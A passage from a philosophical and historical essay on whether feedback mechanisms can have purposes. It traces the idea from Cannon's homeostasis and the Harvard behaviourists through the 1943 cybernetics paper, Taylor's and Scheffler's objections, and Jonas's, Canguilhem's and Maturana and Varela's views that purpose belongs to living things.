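Rosenblueth was a physiologist who worked at Harvard with Walter Cannon from 1930 until the early 1940s. Cannon studied how the body keeps its internal conditions steady, which he called *homeostasis*. For example, a person who gets too hot sweats and one who gets too cold shivers, and both responses bring body temperature back towards its usual level.

Some people close to the work thought its debt to Cannon was obvious. Nahas quotes the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, who wrote in 1950 that Cannon's theory of homeostasis and Rosenblueth and Wiener's theory of teleological mechanisms were both founded on error-operated circuits. Cannon also defended the use of purposes in physiological reasoning, though in a book published in 1945. Pickering credits Rosenblueth's thinking for the 1943 paper's boldest feature, which is that it does not separate machines from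 animals and people.

Nahas accepts that homeostasis influenced cybernetics but doubts that it inspired the account of purpose. Homeostasis keeps an animal alive, whereas a torpedo's steering does not preserve the torpedo. Cyberneticians rarely treated self-maintenance as essential to purpose, perhaps because it would have spoiled their comparison with machines. Rosenblueth, the obvious link to Cannon, later wrote a chapter on homeostasis that did not mention purpose.

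The 1943 definition of a goal supports Nahas, because it fits a steady body temperature no better than it fits the steady speed of Watt's engine. If Cannon's work had been the main model for purpose, we would expect the definition to cover keeping something steady at least as well as it covers catching something.

### Purpose among the Harvard behaviourists

*Behaviourists* wanted psychology to study what animals and people do instead of what they report about their own minds. The best known, John B. Watson, broke behaviour down into elementary reactions. Nahas uses the name *purposive behaviourism* for a looser group who thought that purpose was real and could be found in the behaviour of the whole animal. The group included the philosophers Edwin Holt and Ralph Barton Perry and the psychologist Edward Tolman, all of whom had studied or taught at Harvard.

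In 1915 Holt imagined a small swimming creature with a light-sensitive spot on one side and a fin on the other. When light strikes the spot, the fin beats and turns the creature towards the light. With only this one reflex it swims in circles. Holt compared it to a rocket, which flies wherever it happens to be pointing.

With a second spot and a second fin, arranged the other way round, the creature swims towards the light. If it turns too far to the left, light falls on its right side, the left fin beats, and it swings back. A third reflex, sensitive to heat, can stop it from burning itself. Holt held that the creature now behaves, because what it does depends on an object in its surroundings. Listing the reflexes one at a time doesn't properly describe this behaviour, since neither fin alone would take the creature to the light.

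This is negative feedback, though Holt never called it that. The error is the angle between the creature's heading and the light, and each fin reduces it. Loeb had used animals' movements towards light to argue that biology could do without purpose. Holt found purpose in the way the parts of a similar mechanism worked together, as Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow later did with their machines.

Two years later Perry sorted the adjustments that a system makes to changed conditions into three kinds:

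- *Compensatory* adjustment keeps an existing balance, as a thermostat does when a room cools.
- *Progressive* adjustment creates a new balance and maintains it, as a growing organism does.
- *Preparatory* adjustment acts in advance of a disturbance.

In all of these processes, the surroundings change, the response changes to match, and the result stays the same. Perry thought it might be useful to call them purposive, but doubted that they were purposive in the full sense. A thermostat's response offsets the cold, but in his view that gives no reason to say that it happens *in order to* offset the cold.

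Perry thought that full purpose begins with learning by trial and error. Suppose a hungry cat is shut in a box and tries one movement after another until it finds the latch. Its hunger keeps it trying and determines what counts as success. The movement it settles on is a means to that end, because the cat keeps using it for its results. Perry called the hunger a higher propensity and the movement a lower one. A thermostat has no such division, and the 1943 paper did not require one for purpose, so Perry's objection to simple adjustment applies to the torpedo too.

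Tolman had earlier faced the same difficulty that the words "may be interpreted" caused for Rosenblueth and his co-authors. At first he held that observers see purpose directly in behaviour. His student Zing-Yang Kuo accused him of inferring it from behaviour while claiming to see it there. By 1928 Tolman had conceded that he was inferring purpose, but he insisted that an inferred purpose could still be objective.

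Wiener knew the movement and thought he was improving on it. Nahas documents that he took courses with Holt and Perry between 1911 and 1913, while he was a graduate student in philosophy at Harvard, and corresponded with Perry after leaving for Cambridge. In the 1920s Wiener published on mechanism and teleology. In 1942 he drafted a letter to the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, apparently never sent, in which he wrote that "no behaviorist has ever really understood the possibilities of behavior".

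Whether Wiener took his account of purpose from these men is much less certain. Nahas himself calls the evidence of influence limited and circumstantial. Holt published his swimmer example in 1915 and Perry his three adjustments in 1917, after the courses had ended, so Wiener would have had to hear earlier versions in class or read the later work. Readers in 1950 noticed the similarity, but people working on the same problem with similar methods can reach similar answers independently. Nahas does establish that the central idea, purpose as a relation between a behaving thing and its surroundings, was nearly thirty years old in 1943.

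### From purpose to information

The cyberneticians at first used the old word "teleological" openly. Najafi and Galison trace their later conferences to a group that first met in 1945 as the Teleological Society. From 1946 to 1953 the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, a medical charity, paid for ten conferences, chaired by McCulloch. Mathematicians such as Wiener and John von Neumann met physiologists and psychologists there, and also the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson, who wanted to describe whole societies in terms of feedback.

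In 1948 the New York Academy of Sciences published *Teleological Mechanisms*, a volume that grew out of a meeting two years earlier. The social scientist Lawrence Frank wrote the foreword. According to Nahas, Frank believed that science had been right to reject supernatural purposes, but that explaining everything by its smallest parts had drawn biologists and psychologists away from the organisms and personalities they wanted to understand. He hoped the new mechanisms would provide a "natural teleology" suited to larger wholes. Nahas warns that Frank may not have spoken for everyone in such a varied movement.

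Wiener's own contribution, "Time, Communication and the Nervous System", already left teleology out of its title. According to Mindell, the published version contains more references to feedback theory than the rest of Wiener's writing combined. His book *Cybernetics* came out in the same year, and in 1949 the Macy group adopted that title for its proceedings. By the end of the decade, Nahas finds, "cybernetics" had replaced "teleological mechanisms" as the name for the work, and few people in the movement still discussed teleology.

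"Information" became the central term. In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, published a theory that measures the information in a message by the range of possibilities it was chosen from. If a thermometer can show any of eight equally likely temperatures, one reading carries three bits, because three yes-or-no answers are enough to identify it. *The Scientific Conceptualization of Information* (Aspray, 1985) describes how Shannon, Wiener, McCulloch, von Neumann and others combined ideas from logic, physics, psychology and electrical engineering into a single discipline.

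The new vocabulary had practical advantages. According to the American Society for Cybernetics, the theme of communication gave Mead and Bateson a way to relate their interests to the technical work of McCulloch and Wiener. Engineers could also measure a signal and the noise that corrupted it, but they had no unit for measuring purpose.

But the concept of information cannot replace the concept of purpose. The thermometer reading carries three bits whether it controls a heater, goes into a weather record or reaches nobody, so its information content does not show what the reading is for. A feedback loop needs a signal, and Shannon's theory describes how much information the signal can carry, but it adds nothing to the 1943 paper's account of whether the loop has a goal.

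Rosenblueth and Wiener were still defending their claim in 1950, against the philosopher Richard Taylor. Najafi and Galison write that Wiener by then held that human intention in general was no different from the self-regulation of machines. In 1944 the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring had given Wiener a list of fourteen psychological capacities to reproduce with circuits, and he later added others, such as abstraction. Colleagues called for the 1943 paper to be expanded, but Nahas finds that the movement left its account of purpose unfinished. In his view, the cyberneticians wanted a concept that was useful in research, and did not think that using it committed them to a view about what purpose really is. Biologists later took up the paper's ideas under the name "teleonomy", and had to work out for themselves what purpose is.

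### Artificial intelligence under a separate name

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Shannon asked for money to hold a summer workshop at Dartmouth College on what they called "artificial intelligence". Their proposal rested on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The workshop took place in 1956, and historians usually treat it as the start of the field. The four were familiar with cybernetics. During the war Shannon had worked for the same committee as Wiener and, according to Mindell, had analysed anti-aircraft equipment as a set of feedback networks.

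McCarthy, who chose the name, wrote in a late 1980s review of the book *The Question of Artificial Intelligence* that he had wanted to escape association with cybernetics. He thought its concentration on analogue feedback was misguided, and he did not want to have to either accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. He also recalled that he and Shannon had edited a volume under the cautious title *Automata Studies*, and that he was disappointed when most of the papers turned out to be about automata. This time he wanted a name that stated the aim plainly.

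These are McCarthy's recollections from about thirty years later, and they do not show what the other three thought. They suggest that the split was partly about method and partly about Wiener. None of McCarthy's reasons concerns purpose, and he did not argue that feedback gives a wrong account of it.

Cybernetics and AI did differ in method, however. Pickering contrasts the cybernetic brain, which engages with the world through feedback loops, with the thinking brain of *symbolic AI*, the approach that dominated the new field. Symbolic programs worked on explicit descriptions. The Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote in 1956, took a statement to be proved and worked backwards, looking for simpler statements from which it would follow. Its goal was a formula stored in the computer's memory. By contrast, a torpedo can steer towards the sound of a ship's propellers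 without containing any description of a ship.

Artificial intelligence researchers continued to use correction by error. Newell, Shaw and Simon's next major program, the General Problem Solver, compared descriptions of its current situation and its goal, then chose steps that would reduce the difference. This resembled the feedback Wiener had described, although the program worked on differences between symbolic descriptions, while a servomechanism reduces a difference between physical quantities.

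## The view that purpose requires belief and desire

The philosopher Richard Taylor criticised "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" seven years after it appeared. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, explained that the paper's ideas had gained a significance nobody had seen at first, and that Wiener had described it as a programme for a large body of experiments. Taylor thought its definitions failed. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied, without Bigelow, in the October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science*. In a rejoinder in the same issue, Taylor proposed that a thing acts for a purpose only if it wants something and believes that what it is doing will bring it about.

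### Behaviour, correlation and final condition

The 1943 paper defined behaviour as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings. Taylor pointed out that, by this definition, a still object behaves whenever the things around it move. A milestone, for example, behaves when a lorry drives past.

This does little damage. The milestone supplies no energy, so its behaviour is passive, and in 1943 only active behaviour could be purposeful.

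The definition of a goal is more open to criticism. Rosenblueth and colleagues called it a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. Taylor noticed that they used "correlation" only once and never defined it. He assumed they meant it in the ordinary sense, in which two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship. In that sense, a stone that rolls into a ditch is correlated with the ditch, the nearest church and the Moon, since it lies at a definite distance from each.

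Taylor also considered a stricter sense, a constant relation between kinds of thing, and thought it would not change the argument. One of his examples was the hands of a clock, which is awkward for the 1943 paper because it used the clock as an example of a machine whose performance has no purpose. The hour hand keeps a far more constant relation to the minute hand than torpedoes do to ships, because torpedoes sometimes miss.

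The words "final condition" cause similar trouble, because every process that stops ends in some state. A clock that runs down at ten past three has reached a final condition at a definite time. Rosenblueth and colleagues excluded the clock, arguing that there is no specific final condition towards which its movement "strives". But the definition was supposed to explain striving. Without that word, Taylor seems right that almost anything would count as purposeful, since we could call the end state of any process its goal.

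The best cybernetic answer to Taylor's objections is to interfere with the process and see what happens. If you put a log in the stone's way, the stone stops at the log, and nothing in its movement makes up for the change. If you hold the clock's pendulum still for an hour, the clock runs down an hour later than it would have. If the ship turns, however, the torpedo turns too. A goal is then a state that the object would change its course to reach, whether or not it ends up there. The definition can also replace "correlation" with a named quantity, such as the distance between torpedo and ship. This version covers Watt's governor, which the original definition fitted badly. Taylor's objections therefore defeat the definition as written, but repairing it requires only the negative feedback that was already in the paper.

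The repair requires a careful statement of what negative feedback is. Rosenblueth and colleagues defined it as control by the margin of error relative to a goal. Taylor suggested an equivalent definition, that the effects of an object's behaviour act back on it to oppose whatever it is doing, but this leaves out the goal. When a box slides across a floor, the resulting friction opposes the sliding but does not return the box to any particular spot. A torpedo's steering, by contrast, pushes it left or right depending on which side of the target it is heading for.

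So the definition has to keep the goal, and someone has to specify it. Taylor doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

### The car and the compass needle

In their reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) remark that Taylor seemed to object to nearly everything in the earlier paper. Their most memorable argument is an example, quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, of a car that follows a man along a road "with the clear purpose of running him down". They ask what important difference it makes to our analysis of the car's behaviour whether it is driven by a human being or guided by mechanical sense organs and controls.

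Rosenblueth and Wiener wanted the answer "none". When the man dodges, both cars swerve after him, so anyone who calls one chase purposeful has the same evidence about the other. The example supports their rule that, if purpose is to mean anything in science, observers must be able to recognise it from the act itself, without studying or speculating about the structure of whatever is acting. By this rule, it is irrelevant that the driver has murderous thoughts and the machinery has none.

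They also answered the suspicion that a machine's goals are really human ones. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) recounts their point that a weapon might be organised to kill innocent victims, contrary to its designer's intentions. Suppose someone builds the automatic car to run down one man, and it locks onto another man wearing the same kind of coat. It is natural to say that the car is pursuing the second man, though nobody wanted him dead.

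This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a machine's goal is whatever its maker had in mind. The rule of method is harder to defend. Taylor can agree that the two cars move alike and still say that the purpose in the first case belongs to the driver, who had it while he was waiting at the kerb with the engine off, before there was any chase from which to recognise it. The phrase "clear purpose" also adds information that we could not have got by watching the car follow the man. A driver who wanted to return a dropped wallet would follow him and swerve when he swerved in the same way, until the last few metres.

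The rule also conflicts with the 1943 paper, in which Rosenblueth and colleagues based the concept of purpose on our awareness of voluntary activity and called the purpose of a voluntary act a physiological fact. In 1950 Rosenblueth and Wiener no longer let the observer consult awareness or physiology. This made them more consistent behaviourists, but it removed their main reason for saying that purpose is more than an observer's interpretation.

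They also changed their minds about passive behaviour, and now allowed that some things that supply no energy of their own are purposeful. Their examples were a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel. If you turn a compass needle away from north, the Earth's magnetic field turns it back. The turning force is proportional to the sine of the angle, so it is nearly six times as strong at 30 degrees as at 5. An ordinary roulette wheel had been their example of a machine designed for purposelessness, but a wheel that is heavier on one side tends to stop in the same place.

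This change made Rosenblueth and Wiener's account more consistent, because the needle adjusts to interference and the clock does not. But it also supports part of Taylor's charge, because a cup of tea returns to room temperature whether somebody has heated or chilled it, and few people would say that it has a purpose. Rosenblueth and Wiener could reply that purposefulness comes in degrees, with the needle near the bottom of the scale. That position is coherent, but "purposeful" then means much less than it seemed to when they applied it to the murderous driver.

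The compass also illustrates what Taylor suspected about human purposes. A steel knife left beside it may turn the needle away from north. A sailor will then say that the compass has gone wrong, because the sailor wants it to point north, but the needle has lined up with the magnetic field around it, as it always does.

### Taylor's account of purpose

Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor had not said what he took purpose to be. Taylor conceded that this was fair, denied that it weakened his criticisms, and gave an account in his rejoinder. On this account, behaviour is purposeful if the agent desires some future object, event or state of affairs, believes that a certain way of behaving will help to bring it about, and behaves in that way. He described it as similar to a view the philosopher C. J. Ducasse had published in 1926. He also observed that Perry had reviewed virtually the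 same thesis as his opponents' more than thirty years earlier.

Taylor's account, like Von Glasersfeld's explanation of the man who walks for his health, avoids backward causation because the desire and the belief exist before the behaviour starts.

This view also fits the way people know their own purposes. Taylor accepted that we infer other people's purposes from what they do, but he noted that an agent does not need to observe his own behaviour to know his own. A person walking to the kitchen to make tea, for example, already knows that he wants tea.

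This does not yet show that a purpose is something other than a pattern of behaviour, because there can be two ways of knowing the same fact. You can tell without looking that your arm is raised, while other people have to look, but the fact is the same. A purpose that never leads to behaviour is a better example for Taylor. Suppose you decide to make tea, but the phone rings before you stand up, and you forget about it. You had the purpose for a moment, although an observer would have seen nothing. The purpose must have been a state you were in that would have produced the behaviour if the phone had not rung.

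This goes against the rule that observers must be able to recognise purpose from the act. It leaves open whether the state has to consist of a desire and a belief.

Taylor's three conditions are also not sufficient, at least as a list. Suppose a woman wants to wake her neighbour and believes that a scream would do it. While she is still wondering whether to scream, a spider drops onto her hand, and she screams. She has the desire and the belief, and she does what she believed would work, but she does not scream in order to wake her neighbour. For that, the desire would have to produce the scream and guide it. We would then expect her to correct by error, screaming again, louder, if the neighbour slept on, and stopping once he woke. Feedback therefore helps to explain what it is to act *on* a desire, even if Taylor is right that only creatures with desires have purposes.

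### The mouse that never comes

In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler developed two further difficulties for accounts of purpose based on behaviour. In a 1963 book he illustrated them with a cat crouching in front of a mouse hole from which nothing emerges.

The cat seems to be trying to catch a mouse, but the mouse hole may be empty. The 1943 paper defined a goal as a relation between the behaving object and some other object or event, and said that "signals from the goal" must direct the behaviour at some time. If the hole is empty, there is no mouse for the cat to be related to or receive signals from. Taylor had already raised this problem in his rejoinder.

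People can pursue a goal that does not exist. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an undiscovered planet, later called Vulcan, circled the Sun inside the orbit of Mercury. Astronomers looked for it for decades. There is no such planet, so no signal from it could have guided them.

These cases differ from ordinary failure. The machine that swings more and more widely around a light never hits it, but the light is there and steers the machine throughout, so feedback can explain the failure. Even so, Rosenblueth and colleagues introduced this machine as designed "with the purpose of impinging upon a moving luminous goal". They took the purpose from the designer, in a case where the machine would not have revealed it by reaching the light.

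Perhaps the cat's crouching is directed at catching a mouse if and only if the cat *would* catch a mouse that came out of the hole, persisting if the mouse ran. This proposal doesn't require an actual mouse. Tugby thinks it is probably the best hope for an account that mentions only behaviour and mechanism, but he shows that it gives the wrong answer in some cases. Suppose that the cat's owner would arrive with fresh salmon just as the mouse appeared, and that the cat would turn to the salmon and let the mouse go. The proposal then implies that the crouching was not directed at catching a mouse, although the cat was waiting for one until the salmon arrived.

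We could add a condition that the cat's relevant physical and psychological properties stay the same for long enough. That deals with the salmon, which changes what the cat wants, but not with interference from outside. Tugby adapts an example of a bird of prey that regularly wounds its prey without killing it because it hunts among confusing shadows. The bird keeps its goal, but outside conditions prevent it from succeeding.

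The obvious next step is to exclude obstacles, but they are hard to define. No list of them would be complete. If an obstacle is anything that would prevent the catch, the proposal amounts to saying that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it, which is true of any cat, whatever it is waiting for.

A cybernetician has a better answer, which puts the target inside the system. *The Engineering of Purpose* used a cistern and a governor, whose targets are built into their levers and weights. *The Things We Do* uses a car's cruise control, where the target is easier to separate from the rest of the system. The driver reaches, say, 65 miles an hour and presses a button, and that speed becomes the system's goal. If the car then meets a hill so steep that it slows to 50 with the throttle fully open, it may never do 65 again. But the system still has the setting, and the difference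 of 15 miles an hour between the setting and the measured speed holds the throttle open.

The system that guides the car compares signals from a speed sensor with a value it already holds, which engineers call a reference signal or set point, so nothing has to come from the goal itself. The setting exists on the steep hill just as it does on a flat road, so it can explain the open throttle in both places. An internal target can also explain the salmon case. If the cat has something of the kind, the salmon replaces one target with another, and what the cat would have done next does not change what its target was before.

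Scheffler's difficulty about missing goals therefore defeats the 1943 wording but not the cybernetic view as a whole. However, anyone who gives this answer can no longer insist on recognising purpose from the act alone. An observer who saw the car only on the steep hill could not tell whether the setting was 65 or 80. The observer could find out by watching the car on gentler roads, where it would settle at 65 again and again, and Rosenblueth and Wiener favoured testing an object under varied conditions. But if the car never left the steep hill, its speed would not reveal the setting, even though the car would still have one.

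The answer is also easier to give for a car than for a cat or an astronomer, because speed is a single quantity that the system can measure. An astronomer searching for Vulcan needs something like a description of a planet, and must be able to tell whether a speck of light fits it. Tugby objects that it is difficult to see how simple systems could literally contain representations of their goals. The cruise control doesn't obviously need such a representation, since comparing the car's speed with a stored value is enough to keep the throttle open. But it is much less clear what kind of stored value would make a mouse the cat's target.

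### A mouse, a bird or a bowl of cream

Scheffler's other difficulty is that the cat's crouching fits several goals equally well, such as catching a mouse or catching a bird. Asking what the cat would do does not help, because it would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared within range. By that test, it is crouching at the mouse hole to get cream, and to get anything else that would tempt it away.

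Taylor can say that there is a fact about what the cat desires and that the observer has not yet discovered it. Someone who thinks that purpose consists only of behaviour cannot say this so easily, because if the behaviour fits a mouse, a bird and a bowl of cream equally well, no further fact seems to make one of them the goal.

A cybernetician should ask what keeps the cat crouching at the mouse hole. The cat eventually leaves if the mice abandon the hole and their scent fades, but it stays if the household runs out of cream. Its crouching therefore depends on signs of mice and not on signs of cream, even though it would welcome either. This test improves on asking what the cat would chase, and it requires no appeal to the cat's thoughts. It also works when the hole is empty, since the scent can outlast the mice.

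The test distinguishes a cat seeking a mouse from one seeking cream because different signs go with each goal. It works less well for goals that share their signs. The cat might be after a mouse, any small animal that smells like one, or whatever next moves in the hole. If somebody pushes a toy mouse out on a string, the cat may pounce on it. The cat has reached its goal if it wanted to catch a small moving thing, but has made a mistake if it wanted to catch a mouse.

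The same question arises about machines. During the Second World War, Allied ships towed noisemakers to draw off German torpedoes that steered by sound. When a torpedo turned towards a noisemaker, the torpedo's designers would have said that it had missed its target. But it was steering towards the sound, just as it would have if the sound had come from a ship. The control theorist Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, argues that a natural control system can be organised only around effects on its own inputs, since these include every consequence of its actions that can matter to it. Its behaviour, he writes, is "not a show put on for the benefit of an observer". If that also applies to the torpedo, its goal concerned sound, and hitting a ship was the designers' goal.

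That reply gives a definite answer, but it makes goals narrower than we usually take them to be. It would mean that the cat was never after mice, only certain smells, sights and sensations. It would also mean that the astronomers only wanted to see a speck in the right place, so a convincing fake should have satisfied them. But they wanted a planet, and they would have rejected the speck if they had learned that it was a flaw in the lens.

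The astronomers could do this because they had beliefs about planets, telescopes and how a telescope can mislead an observer about a planet. Taylor's account handles the case well because a desire can be for a planet, and a false belief can lead someone to mistake a flaw in the lens for one. The objection about multiple goals is the hardest for the cybernetic view. More experiments can rule out more candidate goals, and they may be all that an observer needs in practice, including when working out the goal of an AI agent. But what the cat would do in experiments that nobody carries out must depend on something about the cat as it is now. A cybernetician who accepts this has to say what that something is and why it is directed at mice in particular.

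### How much belief does a purpose need?

Taylor and Scheffler give good reasons to think that something inside a system must determine what its goal is. The claim that only a desire and a belief can do this goes further, and Taylor's own use of these words makes it harder to defend. He did not require an agent to think about what it believes. He said that a man whose chair collapses under him may have believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair, and he made similar allowances for desire.

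Without such allowances, Taylor's account would exclude many ordinary human actions, since people rarely think about the chairs they sit on. But if the man's belief is only his readiness to sit down without checking, it is hard to deny that a torpedo has something similar when it steers towards a sound without checking that it comes from a ship. Taylor would have to explain what the man has that the torpedo lacks.

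He could point out that the man's belief guides more than one kind of behaviour. Because he takes the chair to be sound, he might stand on it to change a light bulb, or offer it to a heavy guest. If he notices a crack in one leg, he will immediately stop doing all of these things. The torpedo's response to sound only steers the torpedo. This is a real difference, and observers could test for it. But it concerns how many kinds of behaviour a state can guide, and a machine's state could guide many or few.

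Some philosophers still thought that feedback was enough for purpose. Falk (1981) rejected one of Taylor's arguments and defended negative feedback as an account of purposiveness. He appealed to evolution to explain how feedback systems came to exist in nature without a designer, but admitted that this explanation leaves people dissatisfied because it can never quite eliminate luck.

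## The view that only living things have purposes of their own

Unlike Taylor, who tied purpose to belief and desire, the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas tied it to being alive. On his view, even an amoeba has purposes of its own, but a torpedo has none, however well it steers. He published his case in 1953 as "A Critique of Cybernetics". Nahas recounts that Jonas had studied under Martin Heidegger, left Germany before the war, and probably learned about cybernetics in Canada from the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy. Jonas feared the destructive power of technology. He also suspected that cyberneticians deliberately kept their terms ambiguous so that they could switch between talking about a machine and talking about its maker.

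### Death and the stopped clock

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had defined a goal as a final condition that a thing's behaviour reaches. Jonas pointed out that every animal's behaviour ends in its death, so by this definition death is the goal of life. He concluded that the purpose of a motion is different from the point where it stops.

The repair that answered Taylor also works here if it is applied carefully. Suppose a goal is any state that a thing reaches from many starting points and despite disturbances. Death would then be a goal of a cat, because you can pull the cat out of a river, cure its infections and move it to another country, and it will still die. But a cat chasing a mouse measures its distance from the mouse and acts to reduce it, and nothing in the cat does this for death. Most of its corrections move it away from death. A cybernetician who insists on negative feedback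 can therefore reject Jonas's conclusion, but one who defines goals by reliable outcomes alone cannot.

Barandiaran and Rama (2025), in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, raise the same problem for the newer idea that a goal is an *attractor*. An attractor is a state towards which a system moves from a range of starting points, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. They argue that if goals were simply attractors, a living thing's primary goal would be to die, and it could never fail, since wherever it ended up would count as its goal.

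Jonas also took up the 1943 paper's example of a clock as a machine without a purpose. A clock left to run down does reach a final condition, but we tend to ignore this because people keep clocks wound to tell the time and see its stopping as an interruption. Jonas concluded that the paper described the clock from its user's point of view while claiming to describe only its behaviour.

That criticism of the paper is fair, but the distinction need not depend on the user's point of view, because anyone can tell a clock from a torpedo by interfering with both.

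### The pilot in the torpedo

In 1944 the Japanese navy built a torpedo steered by a man inside it, who watched the target ship and turned the rudder. Jonas thought it obvious that the purpose in such a torpedo is in the pilot. In his view, the hull and the propeller serve that purpose but do not merge with the pilot into "one purposive whole".

If a homing mechanism replaces the man, the torpedo behaves as before, so by the behaviouristic method it is just as purposive. Jonas replied that the torpedo *serves* a purpose in both cases, but that without the man nothing on board *has* one.

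A cybernetician might answer that the pilot is a feedback loop too. Jonas thought that feedback describes how the pilot stays on course but not why he wants to. If the pilot is only following orders, we have to explain his commander's purpose instead, and if the commander is also following orders, we have to explain the purpose of whoever gave those orders. The chain ends only with a person who has what Jonas called "ultimate concerns".

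Part of this argument assumes its conclusion. We attribute the purpose to the pilot because we already know that people have purposes. The homing mechanism has taken over his job, so the question is whether it has also taken over a purpose. Anyone who answers that it can't have, because it is only a mechanism, assumes what Jonas set out to prove.

A real case from the same war is more useful because it doesn't depend on any assumption about machines. The American psychologist B. F. Skinner trained pigeons to steer a gliding bomb by pecking at an image of the target in return for grain. (The military never used them in combat.) The pigeon is alive and its pecking closes the feedback loop, but it wants grain and has no interest in sinking ships. So Jonas is right that something can guide a weapon to its target without having the purpose the weapon serves.

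A homing mechanism might still have a purpose as modest as the pigeon's, such as keeping a signal centred. Jonas needs a reason to think that wanting grain differs in kind from keeping a signal centred, and the example of the pilot doesn't provide one.

### Acting from need

Jonas found that reason in the needs of living things. An animal's body constantly breaks down, and the animal has to rebuild it out of food. An organism exists only as long as it keeps up such activity, whereas a machine such as a torpedo still exists when it isn't running. Jonas later wrote that "'To be' is the organism's intrinsic goal." The pigeon therefore has something at stake in finding grain.

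The contrast is not quite as sharp as Jonas made it. Tardigrades, which are microscopic animals, can dry out, almost stop their metabolism for years, and revive when they get wet. Jonas could say that a dried tardigrade has no purposes until it revives.

Jonas made a related point about the patient with purpose tremor, whom the 1943 paper had compared with an overshooting machine. He objected that the patient is *failing*, because the patient wants to drink. A cybernetician can define failure as a gap between goal and result that does not close, which covers both the patient and the machine. But the gap seems to matter to the patient because he has needs, and the definition leaves this out.

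It is not clear, though, that need amounts to purpose. Perry's objection to calling a thermostat purposive applies here too. A cat will die if it doesn't eat, but it is a further claim that the cat eats *in order to* stay alive. A candle flame also goes out without wax, and its heat melts the wax it will burn next, but few people would say that it melts the wax in order to keep burning.

Jonas knew that observing need from outside would not settle whether something has purposes of its own. He held that "life can be known only by life". In his view, we recognise purpose in other organisms because we are organisms and know from the inside what it is to need something. An observer without a body would see the chemistry of metabolism and miss what it is for. Our experience of need may be how we come to have the idea of purpose, but it is poor evidence about hard cases, because we cannot tell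 from our own hunger whether an amoeba has anything like it or whether a machine lacks it.

Jonas's remaining argument is that cyberneticians can state their theory only by exempting their own thinking from it. They explain other people's purposes as feedback, but when they write a paper they take themselves to be pursuing the truth, and they expect readers to weigh their reasons instead of recording their sentences as output.

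This is the weakest of the arguments. A scientist who revises a theory after comparing a prediction with a measurement is correcting an error, and a physical process can arrive at truths, as an adding machine does. The charge does apply to the 1943 paper's appeal to our awareness of voluntary action. Later cyberneticians deliberately included the observer. In 1968, according to Nahas, Mead and Heinz von Foerster launched *second-order cybernetics*, which studies observers as systems that help to construct what they observe.

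### Canguilhem and Simondon on what machines lack

In a 1947 lecture, "Machine and Organism", the French philosopher and physician Georges Canguilhem held that even a self-regulating machine is an organ of the people who made it, so it is circular to explain living organs by comparing them with machines. When people worked every machine by hand, anyone could see that a pulley extended the arm, but this became easier to forget once machines had their own store of energy.

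He added that a machine is in one sense more purposive than an organism, because its makers give it a single fixed job, whereas one organ can take on another's work. He thought illness shows this flexibility best. A sick person settles into a new and narrower way of living, and health is the capacity to establish new norms when conditions change. The patient with the tremor might learn to brace his elbow on the table, while the overshooting machine keeps correcting the same way.

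Canguilhem's student Gilbert Simondon compared an organism with a crystal in a solution. The crystal grows at its edge and uses up the solution's potential for further growth. An organism preserves its potential to change and solves problems by altering its internal structure as well as its relation to its surroundings. Simondon considered stability only a means, and wrote that a system that had reached complete equilibrium would be "a dead system".

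These are good descriptions of organisms, but they compare organisms with a rather limited range of machines. In 1948 the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a device called the homeostat. Whenever its readings left a set range, it changed its internal connections until it found a stable arrangement. It reorganised itself, though within limits that Ashby had chosen. If flexibility is what matters, organisms and machines may differ only in degree.

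### Systems that produce themselves

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed a difference in kind between living things and the machines people build. In the early 1970s they introduced the term *autopoiesis*, or self-production, for a network of processes that continually makes the components that carry them out, and in doing so separates itself from its surroundings. Their main example was the cell, whose enzymes help to make the molecules of its membrane, while the membrane keeps the enzymes from drifting apart. The cell replaces both as they wear out. A car factory, by contrast, makes cars rather than its own components.

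Autopoiesis is more than keeping a temperature or speed steady. In *Autopoiesis Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, Bich and Arnellos criticise readers who interpret it through Ashby's work, and argue that it necessarily involves self-production and intrinsic instability. Unlike a thermostat, a cell has to keep rebuilding the parts that regulate it.

This seems to be just what Jonas needed, but Maturana and Varela at first drew the opposite conclusion. "Dispensability of Teleonomy", a chapter in their book *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (Maturana and Varela, 1980), argues that notions of purpose are unnecessary for understanding how living things are organised. According to Nahas, they distinguished what happens in a system from what an observer says about it. When an enzyme meets a molecule inside a cell, a reaction follows. An observer who compares the reaction with the later state of the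 cell can say that it helped to keep the cell alive, but that comparison plays no part in producing the reaction. Maturana and Varela were happy to call living things machines, provided that these were understood to be machines that produce themselves.

Varela later changed his mind. *Life after Kant* (Weber and Varela 2002), published the year after his death, rejects the view that observers merely read purpose into organisms. It describes a purposiveness that belongs to the living process itself, as that process establishes its own identity. Nahas points out that the definition of autopoiesis had not changed. Varela had read Jonas and accepted his argument, which starts from our own experience of having purposes.

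So people have used the same biological theory to support both answers, which suggests that the biology did not settle the question. Disagreement continues within the *enactive* approach to the mind, which grew partly out of Varela's work and treats cognition as something living bodies do. *Beyond Control* (2026) reports that some see purposiveness as the core of the approach, while others see it as a "pre-scientific crutch" that mathematics will replace.

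### Purpose without inner experience

Other philosophers have tried to keep Jonas's conclusion without his appeal to experience. Mossio and Bich (2014) argue that "biological systems are what they do", meaning that an organism's activity helps to maintain the conditions for its own existence. This circle is supposed to give the organism the goal of continuing to exist.

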